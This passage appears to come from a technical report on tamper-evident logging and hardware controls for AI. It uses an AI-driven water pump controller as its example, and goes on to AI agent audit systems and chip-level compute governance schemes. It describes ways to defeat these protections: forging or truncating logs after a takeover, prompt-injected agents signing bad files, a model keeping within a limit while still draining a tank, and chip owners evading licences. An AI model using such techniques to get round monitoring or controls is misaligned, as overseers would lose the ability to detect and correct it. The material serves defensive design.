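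HardLog avoids losing entries by pausing any program that attempts an action it would record while the buffer is full, but this lets an attacker slow the machine down. Limiting how many requests the model may send per second would help protect the pump controller against both lost entries and slowdowns.

A second version of Nitro drops repeated entries before sealing them. If the same program makes the same request twice within a second, only the first appears in the log. This removed about half of the entries in tests with everyday programs. For the pump, it could log only the first of 20 rapid requests for 55 litres a minute, and an investigator might want to see all 20. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version for critical infrastructure.

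#### Checking against something else

An auditor can find a missing entry only by comparing the log with an independent source. If the flow meter keeps its own record and shows 55 litres a minute at 14:02, the controller's log should contain a command that explains it. Brömme makes the same point about agents, saying that a monitoring program can check whether a log is complete only if something other than the log determines which events to expect.

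### Entries that were false from the start

Suppose someone tampers with the flow meter so that it reports 38 litres a minute when the real flow is 55. The controller records 38, seals the entry and sends the head to the regulator, and all the checks succeed. A MAC on the meter's messages would reveal changes made on the cable, but not a false reading from the meter itself.

Physical measurements are hard to falsify consistently. A pump moving 55 litres a minute normally uses more electricity than one moving 38, and a second flow meter further down the pipe would also show the difference. To deceive an investigator who has readings from both flow meters and the electricity meter, an attacker would have to falsify all three consistently. For this to work, the devices should use separate keys, and preferably different people should maintain them.

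Hijacked software can also write false entries. Brömme describes a compromised logger that hides the real message between two agents and commits a harmless substitute to the blockchain. Keeping the signing key in a secure chip stops the attacker from copying the key, but the chip will still sign whatever the hijacked program sends.

A dishonest key holder can sign a false record too. Brömme suggests requiring several parties to sign, much like the approvals for a new limit.

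Ahmad and colleagues ignore all entries that a machine writes after a takeover. To do the same, an investigator has to establish when the takeover happened, which is easier if the entries leading up to it have survived.

### Three designs for AI agent records

In 2026, researchers proposed several systems that apply these methods to AI agents. Three of them differ considerably in how much was built and tested.

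| Design | Records | Keys | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Each action, from the model's proposal to its effects | The operator holds a master secret for encryption | Prototype, mostly tested on artificial workloads |
| NovaFabric | A whole agent session, including model calls, tool calls and files | A key custodian, whom everyone has to trust | Experimental system with mixed results |
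| Blockchain-anchored "black box" | Selected messages, approvals and tool calls | Hardware-backed keys suggested | None; the paper is a proposal |

Agent Flight Recorder, the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores eight kinds of information about each action, including the rule a guardrail applied, any human approval, the documents the agent had read, and which other agent delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between models and may be confidential.

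The researchers altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone caught nine out of ten, missing changes to the final entry because no later digest depends on it. Adding hash trees closed this gap, but an attacker who controls the machine could replace the trees as well. The researchers acknowledge that detecting truncation after a takeover requires a copy elsewhere. Only comparison with the published heads revealed a second, forked version of the log.

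The researchers also found that a fixed structure makes a log much easier to search. In one incident, a text search for the relevant guardrail check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers had planted the incident and written the searches themselves, so the benefit may be smaller in real investigations.

NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, packages a session into a single file with a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in an append-only log. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call and tool call. But it captured only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence that the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some types of event.

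NovaFabric can also replay a session by feeding the stored model responses back to the agent. Replay made no live model calls in ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric lost no records, but it could accept only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 26 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports these shortcomings and six defects found during the evaluation. An outsider should be able to verify the records with standard tools, but no independent party had yet tried.

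Brömme's design is the least developed but the most specific about what to preserve. In his example, a security agent finds a fault, a second agent recommends a repair, a person approves it and a third agent carries it out. The system would commit separately to the approval and to the exact parameters of the repair, so an auditor could check whether the third agent did what the person had approved. For the pump, the equivalent would be a signed emergency limit of 60 next to a record of the flow that the model requested.

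### Erasing personal data

The pump's log contains personal data once it records who logged in. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have such data erased, with exceptions such as when another law requires the company to keep it. But if the company removes an employee's name from entry 2, the digests of that entry and every later one change, just as they would if an attacker had edited it.

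The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The entry contains only a digest of the name, and the name is in a separate file that the company can delete. Brömme uses this arrangement, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues.

A digest of a name alone offers little protection. If the company has 200 employees, anyone can hash all 200 names and see which result matches. The controller should therefore hash the name together with a long random value and store that value next to the name. Once the company deletes both, nobody can test a guess against the digest.

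Deleting a file doesn't remove it from backups or from a write-once disk. But if the company has encrypted the data, it can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key. This is called cryptographic erasure. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key so that the operator can show an auditor selected entries without revealing the rest. The operator could also erase an entry by destroying its key.

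The system calculates these keys instead of generating them at random. A master secret produces a key for each batch of entries, and the batch key produces a key for each entry. Deleting one entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the operator can use the batch key to calculate the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out and say the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. But the operator can also recalculate the batch key from the master secret, so the operator would have to destroy or replace that too. A random key for each employee, kept in a table from which the company can delete single rows, would be simpler for the pump.

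It is uncertain whether cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps its records and whether the remaining details still identify someone. An entry such as "someone logged in at pump 3 at 02:10" may identify the person to anyone who has seen the night shift's schedule.

An insider could also use erasure to destroy evidence. An administrator who allowed 55 litres a minute could request the deletion of their own data and so erase the whole entry. The controller should therefore encrypt only the name and leave "requested 55, allowed" readable. The log should also record each erasure and who approved it.

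### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in water supply. If ordinary code in the controller enforces the pump's limit, the company might argue that the model is not a safety component, but a regulator could disagree.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery.

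Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require a blockchain or any cryptographic protection against tampering. An ordinary log file that an administrator can edit might therefore meet the article's wording. The Act also requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months, which can conflict with an employee's request for erasure during that time. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations may cover this, but a company that keeps names separate from events will have less need to rely on it.

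According to Brömme, the provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in some severe cases. If the pump bursts a pipe, investigators have about two weeks to work out which limit was in force and what the model requested. If the log file is editable, they first have to find out whether anyone has changed it.

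## Combining the three mechanisms in one controller

A pump controller with write-once keys, separated executable memory and a hash-chained log must use them in the right order. If it derives its logging key too early, for example, an altered program could receive a genuine key and write records that the company's server accepts. The mechanisms also depend on one another, so a weakness in one can let an attacker bypass the others.

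### From power-on to a recorded command

Suppose the power returns at 14:00 after a cut. The pump is off, and so is the controller's network connection. A controller with all three mechanisms could then work as follows:

1. The boot ROM checks the maker's public key against the root key digest in write-once memory. It uses the key to check the boot program and the control program.
2. The boot program closes executable memory to writing. It makes the control program executable but not writable, makes data memory non-executable, and locks these permissions until the next restart.
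3. The boot program hashes the control program in its locked memory. It derives the log's starting key from this digest, a secret of its own and the number of times the controller has started. It then erases its secret and starts the control program.
4. The control program checks the configuration's signature and version number, copies the limit of 40 litres a minute into working memory and makes that region read-only.
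5. The control program writes the first log entry. This contains the digests of the configuration and the control program, and the last chain head from before the power cut. Only then does the controller connect to the network.
6. At 14:02:05, the model requests 35 litres a minute. The control program compares 35 with 40 and allows it.
7. The control program adds "requested 35, allowed" to the hash chain, calculates the authentication code, replaces the key and saves the result.
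8. The control program sends the command to the pump's motor. A second later, it adds an entry with the flow meter's reading.

If the model requests 55 instead, the controller records "requested 55, refused" in step 7 and skips step 8.

This sequence is a sketch that combines published techniques, and a real chip may need a different sequence. For instance, if a chip can only lock all its memory permissions at once, the boot program has to load the configuration before step 2.

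### Why the order matters

The boot program has to lock the control program's memory before hashing it. Some circuits, such as network interfaces, can write to memory without going through the processor. If an attacker used one to change the program after the hash but before the lock, the altered program would get the genuine logging key. Locking first prevents this, because any change made before the lock leads to a different key and the lock blocks later changes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that Trustlite, an earlier attestation design, has a related vulnerability to malware that moves itself around in memory.

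A different key reveals that the program was altered but does not stop it from running the pump, so the controller should keep circuits that control equipment like the pump switched off until step 5.

The controller has to log the configuration's digest before any command because later entries don't repeat the limit, so an investigator has to look back to the digest to identify it. If the engineer installs a new limit during operation, the controller has to log the new digest before it checks another command.

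The record is sealed before the pump is released, so if the power fails between steps 7 and 8, the log shows that the controller allowed 35 even though the pump never started. The flow reading after each command shows whether the pump ran. If that reading is missing, the investigator knows only that the controller gave permission.

#### A new key at every start

If the controller derived its starting key only from the code and the boot program's secret, every restart would produce the same starting key and the same keys for all later entries. Suppose the controller restarted on Monday and again on Tuesday. A thief who broke in after the fifth entry in Tuesday's log would find the sixth key and could use it to forge Monday's log from the sixth entry on.

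Including the number of starts gives each start its own keys. The controller sends the server an encrypted copy of each starting key and a certificate, issued by the boot program, that identifies the code. The server can then reject a key that belongs to an unapproved program.

The controller must also prevent an attacker from rolling back the count. An attacker who could force frequent restarts would soon use up a counter made of write-once bits, so a rewritable hardware counter is probably safer.

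### Attacks and defences

The table covers the controller with its optional additions, such as a separate audit device and regular copies of the chain head sent to the regulator.

| Attack | What prevents it | What only reveals it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key replaced | Root key digest in write-once memory | The server's identity check, if someone swaps the whole chip | A thief with the maker's private key, who doesn't need to replace anything |
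| Limit edited | Signature check, then read-only memory | Configuration digest in the log, if the edit came before loading | A hijacked program that skips the comparison |
| Old configuration restored | Version counter | Configuration digest in the log | An old file that the company never ruled out |
| Code injected | Separated executable memory | Attestation after a restart, if the code is still there | An attacker who can change the memory permissions |
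| Existing code reused | Shadow stack and control-flow integrity, in part | A report of the program's path | Changes to data that leave the path normal |
| Past record edited | Separate audit device | Hash chain with changing keys or a saved head | Changes made before sealing |
| Newest records removed | Separate audit device | Running tag, hardware counter or saved head | The contents of the lost entries |
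| False record written | Secret logging key, but only against outsiders | Separate meters | False readings that agree with one another |
| Logging key stolen | Hardware that lets only the logging code use the key | Two different continuations of the same log | Entries written after the theft |
| Bad configuration properly signed | Several signers and a fixed maximum | The signatures, which show who approved it | A bad rule below the maximum that every signer approves |
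| Chip attacked physically | Nothing reliably, though detectors and meshes make it harder | Broken seals, or a missing secret after erasure | A patient attacker with the device and good equipment |

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines how AI agents that sign documents and software can put a valid signature on a bad file. Keeping the private key in a chip stops an agent from leaking it, as one widely used agent framework did after a single malicious email. But once the agent has permission to use the chip, the chip can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one caused by text an attacker planted.

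Sambrook and Sovio propose that the operator commit to the digest of the intended document in advance, so that the system can compare it with the document about to be signed. A person has to approve any request from the agent that has no such digest. The water company could do the same for new limits. This would stop malware on the signing computer from replacing 40 with 400, but it wouldn't stop an engineer who meant to sign 400.

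Otsuka and colleagues point out that neither protected hardware nor an audit trail can establish that an agent's intent was legitimate. The hardware runs whatever code it receives, and the audit trail records whatever the agent does. If the model ran the pump at 39 litres a minute all night to empty the tank, every command would be within the limit and every record would be accurate. Preventing this would require another rule, such as a minimum tank level.

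### Removing one mechanism at a time

Suppose the controller kept its root key digest and device secret in ordinary flash. An attacker who gained write access once could replace the digest with that of their own key and install their own control program. The boot program would then lock the malicious program into memory, where the memory permissions would protect it. The log would lose its protection too, because the attacker could copy the device secret and calculate the logging keys on another computer, including keys from earlier starts. Only log heads saved elsewhere would still reveal changes to old entries.

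*Audit journal*, part of the documentation for a security key (a small device for logging in to websites), describes a log that depends on write-once storage. The device signs the log's chain head with a key derived from a write-once secret. If nobody has written that secret, the device still keeps a log but does not sign the head, because anyone could reproduce the signature, so it would prove nothing.

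Without separated executable memory, an attacker could again send instructions inside a message and have the processor run them. The root key digest would be intact, but the injected code would start after the signature check, inside a program that already held the current logging key. The code could then raise the limit and seal false records, although entries from before the break-in would still be protected. If the start-up code hadn't blocked writes to the write-once memory, the injected code might also revoke every spare key and permanently disable the controller.

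The loss would be smaller than it appears, because an attacker can do much of this by reusing existing code. Separated memory mainly makes the attack take more work. It also makes the program easier to restore if the attacker can't install lasting code.

Replacing the hash-chained log with an ordinary file would do less damage at first. The signature checks and memory permissions would still work, but the company would lose information it needs to maintain them. Suppose a thief used a stolen signing key to install a limit of 90 for one night and then deleted the record. The company wouldn't know to revoke the key. If it suspected a theft but couldn't tell which key was stolen, it might use up several spares unnecessarily.

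An attacker who erased the evidence of a bug in the pump controller could also exploit that bug again after every restart.

### Governable AI and its proof

Governable AI (Wang et al., 2025) is one of the few published designs for a controller that checks an AI model's commands against signed rules. A trusted computing platform with a TPM checks the operating system and then the rule-checking program, which contains the public key for the rules. To replace that key, an attacker would have to alter the program, which would then fail its signature check.

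The design assumes that the model runs on a separate device from the system it acts on, that it can attack only through software and networks, and that people can write adequate rules. Software attacks on hardware components are still in scope. The rules have to cover only present and near-future risks, because people can update them.

In the prototype, Linux refused to load an altered rule file or checking program. In the route-planning trial, the checker raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from as low as 10% to 100%. The trial used ten random maps of each size, with ten attempts on each map, and involved no attacker.

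The proof makes three idealised assumptions about cryptography: each public key has exactly one private key, verifying a signature reverses the signing, and no two inputs have the same digest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the controller loads exactly the program and rules that the authorised people signed. If those rules are adequate, every command that leaves the controller is acceptable.

The mathematics has two problems. Verification reverses signing in RSA, but in Ed25519, which Wang and colleagues also list as suitable, it only returns a yes or no. The printed formula for the rule check compares the digest of the signed rules with itself, but presumably should compare it with the digest of the loaded file. Neither problem undermines the idea that a signature check detects an altered file.

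The limits of the model matter more:

- **Old rules.** The proof considers one good set of rules. It doesn't cover an older set with a valid signature. The prototype checks version numbers, but this check is not part of the proof.
- **Running code.** The proof covers the signature check at loading and assumes that the program then behaves as designed. It doesn't model a buffer overflow that changes a rule in working memory.
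- **Records.** The proof has no statement about logs. The prototype writes failed checks to the ordinary system logs, which an attacker with full control might be able to edit.
- **Physical attack.** The second assumption excludes it.

Governable AI therefore provides a reasonable way to load the pump's limit, but the controller would still need to protect the limit in memory and the record of how it was applied.

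### Tests of partial combinations

A brief search of the research literature found no test of all three mechanisms in one controller. Such a test may exist, particularly inside a company, but the available evidence comes from devices that combine only some of them.

*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) describes the closest design. Its hardware records the program's jumps in a log that all software can read but none can change. Only a small trusted program can use the key that authenticates the log, and no software can alter that program while the device runs. If other software tries to break these rules, the chip resets and always runs the trusted program first.

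Caulfield and colleagues built ACFA on a reprogrammable chip and tested it with three small applications, including a syringe pump. One run of the syringe pump produced 3.6 kilobytes of log data. With half a kilobyte of log memory, the device sent nine reports to the server, and with one kilobyte it sent seven. The extra circuits added about 18.7% to the processor core's hardware and 1.6% to its power consumption.

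ACFA still differs from the pump controller in three ways. It reports changes to the application's code but doesn't prevent them. Its standard log records jumps instead of commands and decisions. Its reports use one fixed key, so it lacks the forward integrity that changing keys provide.

The security key in *Audit journal* comes closer on storage and logging. It combines a write-once secret, secure boot and a hash chain. On request, it signs the head of the chain together with a fresh random number. According to its documentation, the log is only as trustworthy as the firmware that writes it. The signing key stays the same regardless of the firmware's digest, so an attacker who hijacked the running firmware could probably write a false log and have the device sign it. The documentation doesn't mention separated executable memory or report an independent test.

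Sokolov's trial used an imitation TPM, and a study on real hardware is planned next. That study would be useful because ACFA, CARAMEL, VRASED and Governable AI don't cover physical attacks. Researchers have attacked write-once memory physically and tested logs against software attackers, but someone with the pump controller on a workbench could use both kinds of attack.

### When the log is full or unreachable

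If the controller can't write a record, it has to either stop the pump or keep it running without a record. Stopping cuts off the water, while continuing could let an attacker disable the log and then act unseen.

Makers of hardware security modules, which companies use to store signing keys, face the same choice. According to Yubico's *Logging and Logs*, the YubiHSM 2 has room for 62 log entries and normally overwrites the oldest when the log is full. In a stricter mode, it refuses any command it can't log, until someone retrieves the entries. People can still connect to the module when the log is full, because otherwise nobody could retrieve the entries. The module counts the logins and power-ups it couldn't record.

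Larger modules can also stop processing some commands. Thales' *Audit Logging General Advice and Recommendations* explains that the module writes to its own small memory when the audit disk is full, and that normal cryptographic commands fail once that memory is also full. Entrust's *nShield Audit Log Service* warns that some modules will not process certain commands until someone transfers and removes their logs.

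A pump controller with room for only 62 log entries would fill its log in 31 seconds at one command a second, since each command produces two entries. It therefore needs much more storage than a signing device. It could compress old history, as the security key does. When its 128-entry log is full, the key adds the oldest entry to a running digest before deleting it. The owner can still prove that the entry existed but can no longer read it.

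An unreachable server is a more likely problem for a remote pump. In ACFA's strict version, the device waits indefinitely for the server to confirm each report. Caulfield and colleagues consider this appropriate where software integrity matters most, such as in a nuclear facility, and question why anyone would want to keep a compromised program running. But a lost connection doesn't prove the program is compromised, and people may need the water. Caulfield and colleagues also suggest letting the program continue for a fixed time before the device checks again for a reply.

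Waiting also slows a device that is working normally, though this hardly matters for a pump. Lengert and colleagues found that with a network delay of 100 milliseconds, ACFA lengthened the running time of four applications by 49% to 71%, compared with attestation that doesn't guarantee delivery. CARAMEL, which sends one half of the log while the program fills the other, lengthened it by 25% to 41% with the same amount of log memory and by 16% to 23% with twice as much.

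These designs need special circuits, but *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) achieves guaranteed delivery on existing commercial chips. It uses the protected area that some processors already have, and pauses the application while waiting for the server.

For the pump, the response could depend on what has failed:

| Failure | Possible response | What an attacker gains by causing it |
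|---|---|---|
| Server unreachable | Continue with the local log, but accept no higher limit | More time in which to delete recent entries |
| Log almost full | Save the remaining space for refusals, logins and new limits | A less detailed record of normal operation |
| Storage broken | Ignore the model, run at a fixed safe flow and count missed events | A pump that stays at that flow until someone repairs it |

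The fixed flow is a compromise that gives the town some water without letting the model issue unrecorded commands. The engineer should sign the flow in advance, and the controller should hold it in locked memory so that it remains available when the storage fails.

### Repairs and permanent settings

A permanent setting stops an attacker from undoing a protection, but it also stops the company from correcting a mistake. It seems sensible to make permanent only settings that the company will never need to reverse, such as the requirement to check signatures. The company should still be able to replace the configuration, the control program and the server's address through signed updates.

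Some settings can be locked in ordinary use without being permanent for the life of the chip. Yubico offers three choices for the strict logging mode: off, on, or on until a factory reset. With the third choice, an administrator can't turn off strict logging for a night without resetting the device. The water company could use a similar setting for the controller's log, with a reset that also erased the controller's identity so that the server would detect the reset.

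A software update affects all three mechanisms. Before the update, the old control program seals a final log entry containing the new program's digest and sends the chain head to the server. The controller then restarts and installs the update before it locks executable memory. The new program gets a different logging key because its digest is different. Its first entry contains the old chain head. An investigator can therefore follow the log across the update.

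If the new program fails and the controller returns to the old one, the old program gets a fresh logging key because the number of starts has increased.

### One chip or a separate guard

The simplest design puts the network connection, the limit, the keys and the log on one chip. This is cheaper and leaves fewer wires for an attacker to tap. But a bug in the network code could then expose the limit, keys and log, and a single fault induced by an attacker can affect several protections at once.

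An alternative is to place a small guard between the controller and the motor. *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control* (Lerner, 2015) describes an early example, TAIGA. Its guard monitors all of the controller's communications and overrides any action that breaks the specifications for the physical process. The controller's processor can't reach the guard, so malware that takes over the processor can't switch the guard off. Lerner compares the guard to a mechanical interlock, a device that physically prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state.

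TAIGA can also predict a violation and intervene before it happens if it has an accurate model of the process. For the pump, such a guard might calculate that the current flow of 39 litres a minute will empty the tank in ten minutes, even though that rate is within the limit.

TAIGA accepts authenticated changes to certain values, but only within a set range, and it accepts no changes to its code. This gives the pump a fixed maximum that doesn't depend on the control program. But someone has to visit the pump to fix a bug in the guard. Lerner used formal analysis to look for errors beforehand, which is more practical for a small guard than for a complete controller. TAIGA doesn't address physical attacks, so a technician could still connect the motor directly to a power supply.

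Lerner allows the guard to be either external hardware or configurable circuits on the controller's own chip. The processor's software can't reach a guard on the same chip, but a voltage glitch might disturb both the guard and the processor. A separate chip with its own power supply would make it harder to disturb both at once, though the company would have another device to provision and replace.

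TAIGA's main purpose is to keep the physical process safe, so the pump would still need an audit record. The guard could record every command it passes to the motor and seal the record with its own key. A hijacked controller could then no longer run the pump at 39 and leave a record of 35. But the controller could still hide a request that it never forwarded, because the guard can record only the commands that reach it. To record refused requests reliably, the guard would have to receive the model's requests directly and decide itself which to refuse.

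## AI chips whose owner may be the attacker

Unlike the water company with its pump controller, the owner of an AI accelerator may want the chip's protections to fail. If a government permits exports of accelerators only for approved uses, or two countries agree to limit the training of large models, whoever holds the chips could gain by changing the settings that restrict them or the records of what they computed. This owner has good laboratories, thousands of identical chips and years to work on defeating the protections. A data centre can ruin a few dozen accelerators in the attempt and report them as broken, whereas a thief who wrecks a single stolen controller while reading its secret may end up with nothing.

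O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, survey ways to deal with such owners. They note that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from outsiders, whereas here the user is a possible attacker. The right protection depends on how much the owner fears discovery. Someone who cheats in secret must avoid leaving traces, so tamper-evident hardware and surprise inspections may be enough. Someone who breaks the agreement openly won't care about a broken seal, and only a chip that stops working would hold them back.

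### Licences delivered by a firmware update

The simplest proposal uses hardware that many accelerators already have. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes offline licensing, in which an accelerator runs only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup>, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The chip handles it as follows:

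1. At start-up, secure boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key.
2. The firmware uses this key to check the licence's signature and confirms that the licence names this chip.
3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and records the new number.
4. It counts down the allowed cycles. At zero, it halts until the owner supplies another licence.

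An owner who could restore an old copy of the licence record could reuse one licence forever. Petrie would therefore count licences in spare write-once bits, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one bit and lasted six days, 100 bits would run out in under 20 months, so each licence would have to last longer. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh random number at every start and wait for a signed reply, which requires no lasting record.

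According to Nvidia's documentation, its H100 accelerator verifies firmware signatures and rejects old versions. Petrie concludes that the H100 has the main features the scheme requires, and estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The scheme would work better against smugglers than against a state, because it depends on a single signature check, which an attacker might skip with a well-timed voltage glitch. It would also fail if someone stole the maker's signing key or bribed an employee who can use it.

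### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie followed this up in 2025 with two hardware designs, one of them with Onni Aarne. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator. Each block generates a random number and accepts a licence only if the authority has signed that number. The licence allows a set number of operations, after which the block stops a small but essential piece of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. One stopped block can make the results wrong, so an attacker has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

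In the main design, the blocks store no secret that an attacker could extract. The authority's public key is part of the circuit pattern, so nobody can change it after manufacture. This prevents anyone from programming the wrong key, but it also means that thieves who got the matching private key could unlock every chip with that public key for as long as the chips last. Petrie suggests splitting the authority among several parties and using different keys for different batches. Chips made from the same masks have the same pattern, so each batch would need at least one altered mask.

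Antifuses appear only in variants of the block, which Petrie would mix in so that one unexpected weakness doesn't defeat every block. A block without a random number generator could number its licences instead, using about 2,000 antifuse bits for five years of daily licences. Another variant needs no cryptography, because the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After 100 licences, an owner who saved them all would know up to half of the secret. Petrie calculates that guessing the 25 unknown bits of a new licence would then take about a year at one guess a second.

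This seems optimistic, because some random choices will consist mostly of bits that the owner already knows. On average, the owner knows half of the 50 bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit is right with probability 3/4. If the block chooses new bits after every wrong guess, each attempt succeeds with probability (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, the owner would succeed in about three weeks on average. The block should therefore keep requesting the same bits until it receives the right answer, even after a restart, so it must store its choice in memory that survives a power cut.

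Thousands of blocks help most against attacks that must defeat each one separately, such as rewiring the chip with an ion beam. A flaw in the shared design would affect every copy. A glitch in the power supply could also disturb many blocks at once, which is why Petrie wants the blocks to run their checks at random times.

### A processor in a sealed enclosure

An off-switch can't distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. In *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a separate guarantee processor that monitors what the accelerator does and can block it. They consider the network card a promising place for this processor because accelerators in different machines exchange data through these cards. A sealed enclosure surrounds the processor and the accelerator. Breaking into it can trigger a response that permanently disables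 the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into the chip or writing antifuses throughout it.

The rules are signed software, and an update takes effect only if enough of the agreed parties have approved it. Changing one number within a set range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. An owner might not install a stricter rule, so the accelerator needs a new licence from time to time. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that may run. The parties could agree on a minimum version that slows the accelerators but can't be revoked by any later update. This would prevent the other parties from shutting down a country's chips, but a security flaw in that version would be permanent unless the owner agreed to fix it.

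The device's secret key could come from the enclosure itself. A physically unclonable function (PUF) would calculate the key from tiny manufacturing differences in a conductive mesh inside the walls. Drilling changes the mesh, so the device can no longer calculate the key. This works without a battery, but measuring the mesh may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The enclosure would therefore need other sensors. If the key's only use is to decrypt the accelerator's firmware, a single leaked decrypted copy would let the owner run every accelerator they had broken open.

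#### Counting operations across many chips

The guarantee processor can record how much computation went into a model, which some AI laws use as a rough measure of its capability. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends a result back. If the processors passed on only running totals, A's processor would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each processor send a separate count for every accelerator that contributed, so A's processor reports 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For a million accelerators, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

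An owner could get around the limit on operations per run by bringing in the results of an earlier training run as outside data, so the processor logs the data's digest. It can also require either an auditor's confirmation that people produced the data or proof that the data existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> by chaining runs would take more than two years.

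#### Heat, repairs and determined states

The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also a problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If nobody may open the enclosures, the owner has to install spare accelerators in them from the start.

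Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Their best argument is that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A spy may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model's weights, but a country that wants to escape a limit on training has to open thousands, and each one takes time and equipment.

### Guards, network taps and outside checks

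Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which rival countries don't have to trust any chip in common. Seals, PUFs and signing keys may add protection, but the system never relies on them alone. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, and describes the paper as a working draft.

Nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the doping, the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct. The change adds no circuits and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

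The system relies instead on physical access control and on checks by several parties:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that the accelerators can communicate with the outside only through known cables.
2. A simple device called a network tap copies the traffic on those cables and hashes it in small groups. It has fixed circuits and runs no software.
3. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both the owner and the verifier. The owner recalculates them to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
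4. The owner keeps the traffic itself. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed evaluation room on the site.
5. At least three computers in the room, from different supply chains, compare the data with the hashes and repeat the AI model's calculation. They release a short verdict only if they all agree.

The verifier is an outside witness, so the owner can't rewrite the record afterward. No accelerator holds a key that the owner could steal. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts. A splitter, for instance, can be two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

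Checking a random sample of records keeps the work manageable. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all records are false, however large the data centre is. A cheat who falsifies one record in a million would probably escape a single audit, but would have to escape every later one too, because the hashes remain on file. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software.

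The weak points are mostly outside the chips. An owner could try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks such channels could realistically be limited to less than a few kilobits a second, but not closed completely. A mismatch can also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray, so the parties would need to agree on a procedure for telling errors from cheating.

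Which approach is better depends largely on where the chips are. Guards and taps work in data centres that the owner has declared and opened to inspectors. They don't cover smuggled accelerators, and a country that expels the inspectors keeps a working data centre. A licence scheme could stop the chips in both cases if the owner can't defeat it. For a declared data centre, MIRI's approach seems safer, because an owner who secretly breaks a chip's protections still has to explain the chip's network traffic. The two approaches could also work together, and Petrie and Aarne suggest adding cameras, seals and random inspections.

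### What exists and what it might cost

These designs use many parts that already exist, but the works that propose them don't report a complete system:

| Proposal | Existing parts | Only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Secure boot on the H100; Intel's paid licences for extra chip functions | Firmware that checks a regulator's licence |
| Embedded off-switches | Compact circuits for checking signatures and for generating random numbers | An accelerator containing the blocks |
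| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures an accelerator's power use; certified enclosures for small cryptographic devices | The complete guarantee processor and an enclosure for accelerators |
| MIRI's system | A network switch that removes hidden signals; software that exactly reproduced the calculations of a small language model | The combined taps, guards and evaluation room |

The figure of 0.5% for the off-switches' share of the chip's area is calculated from transistor counts. Cankaya set MIRI's requirement of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

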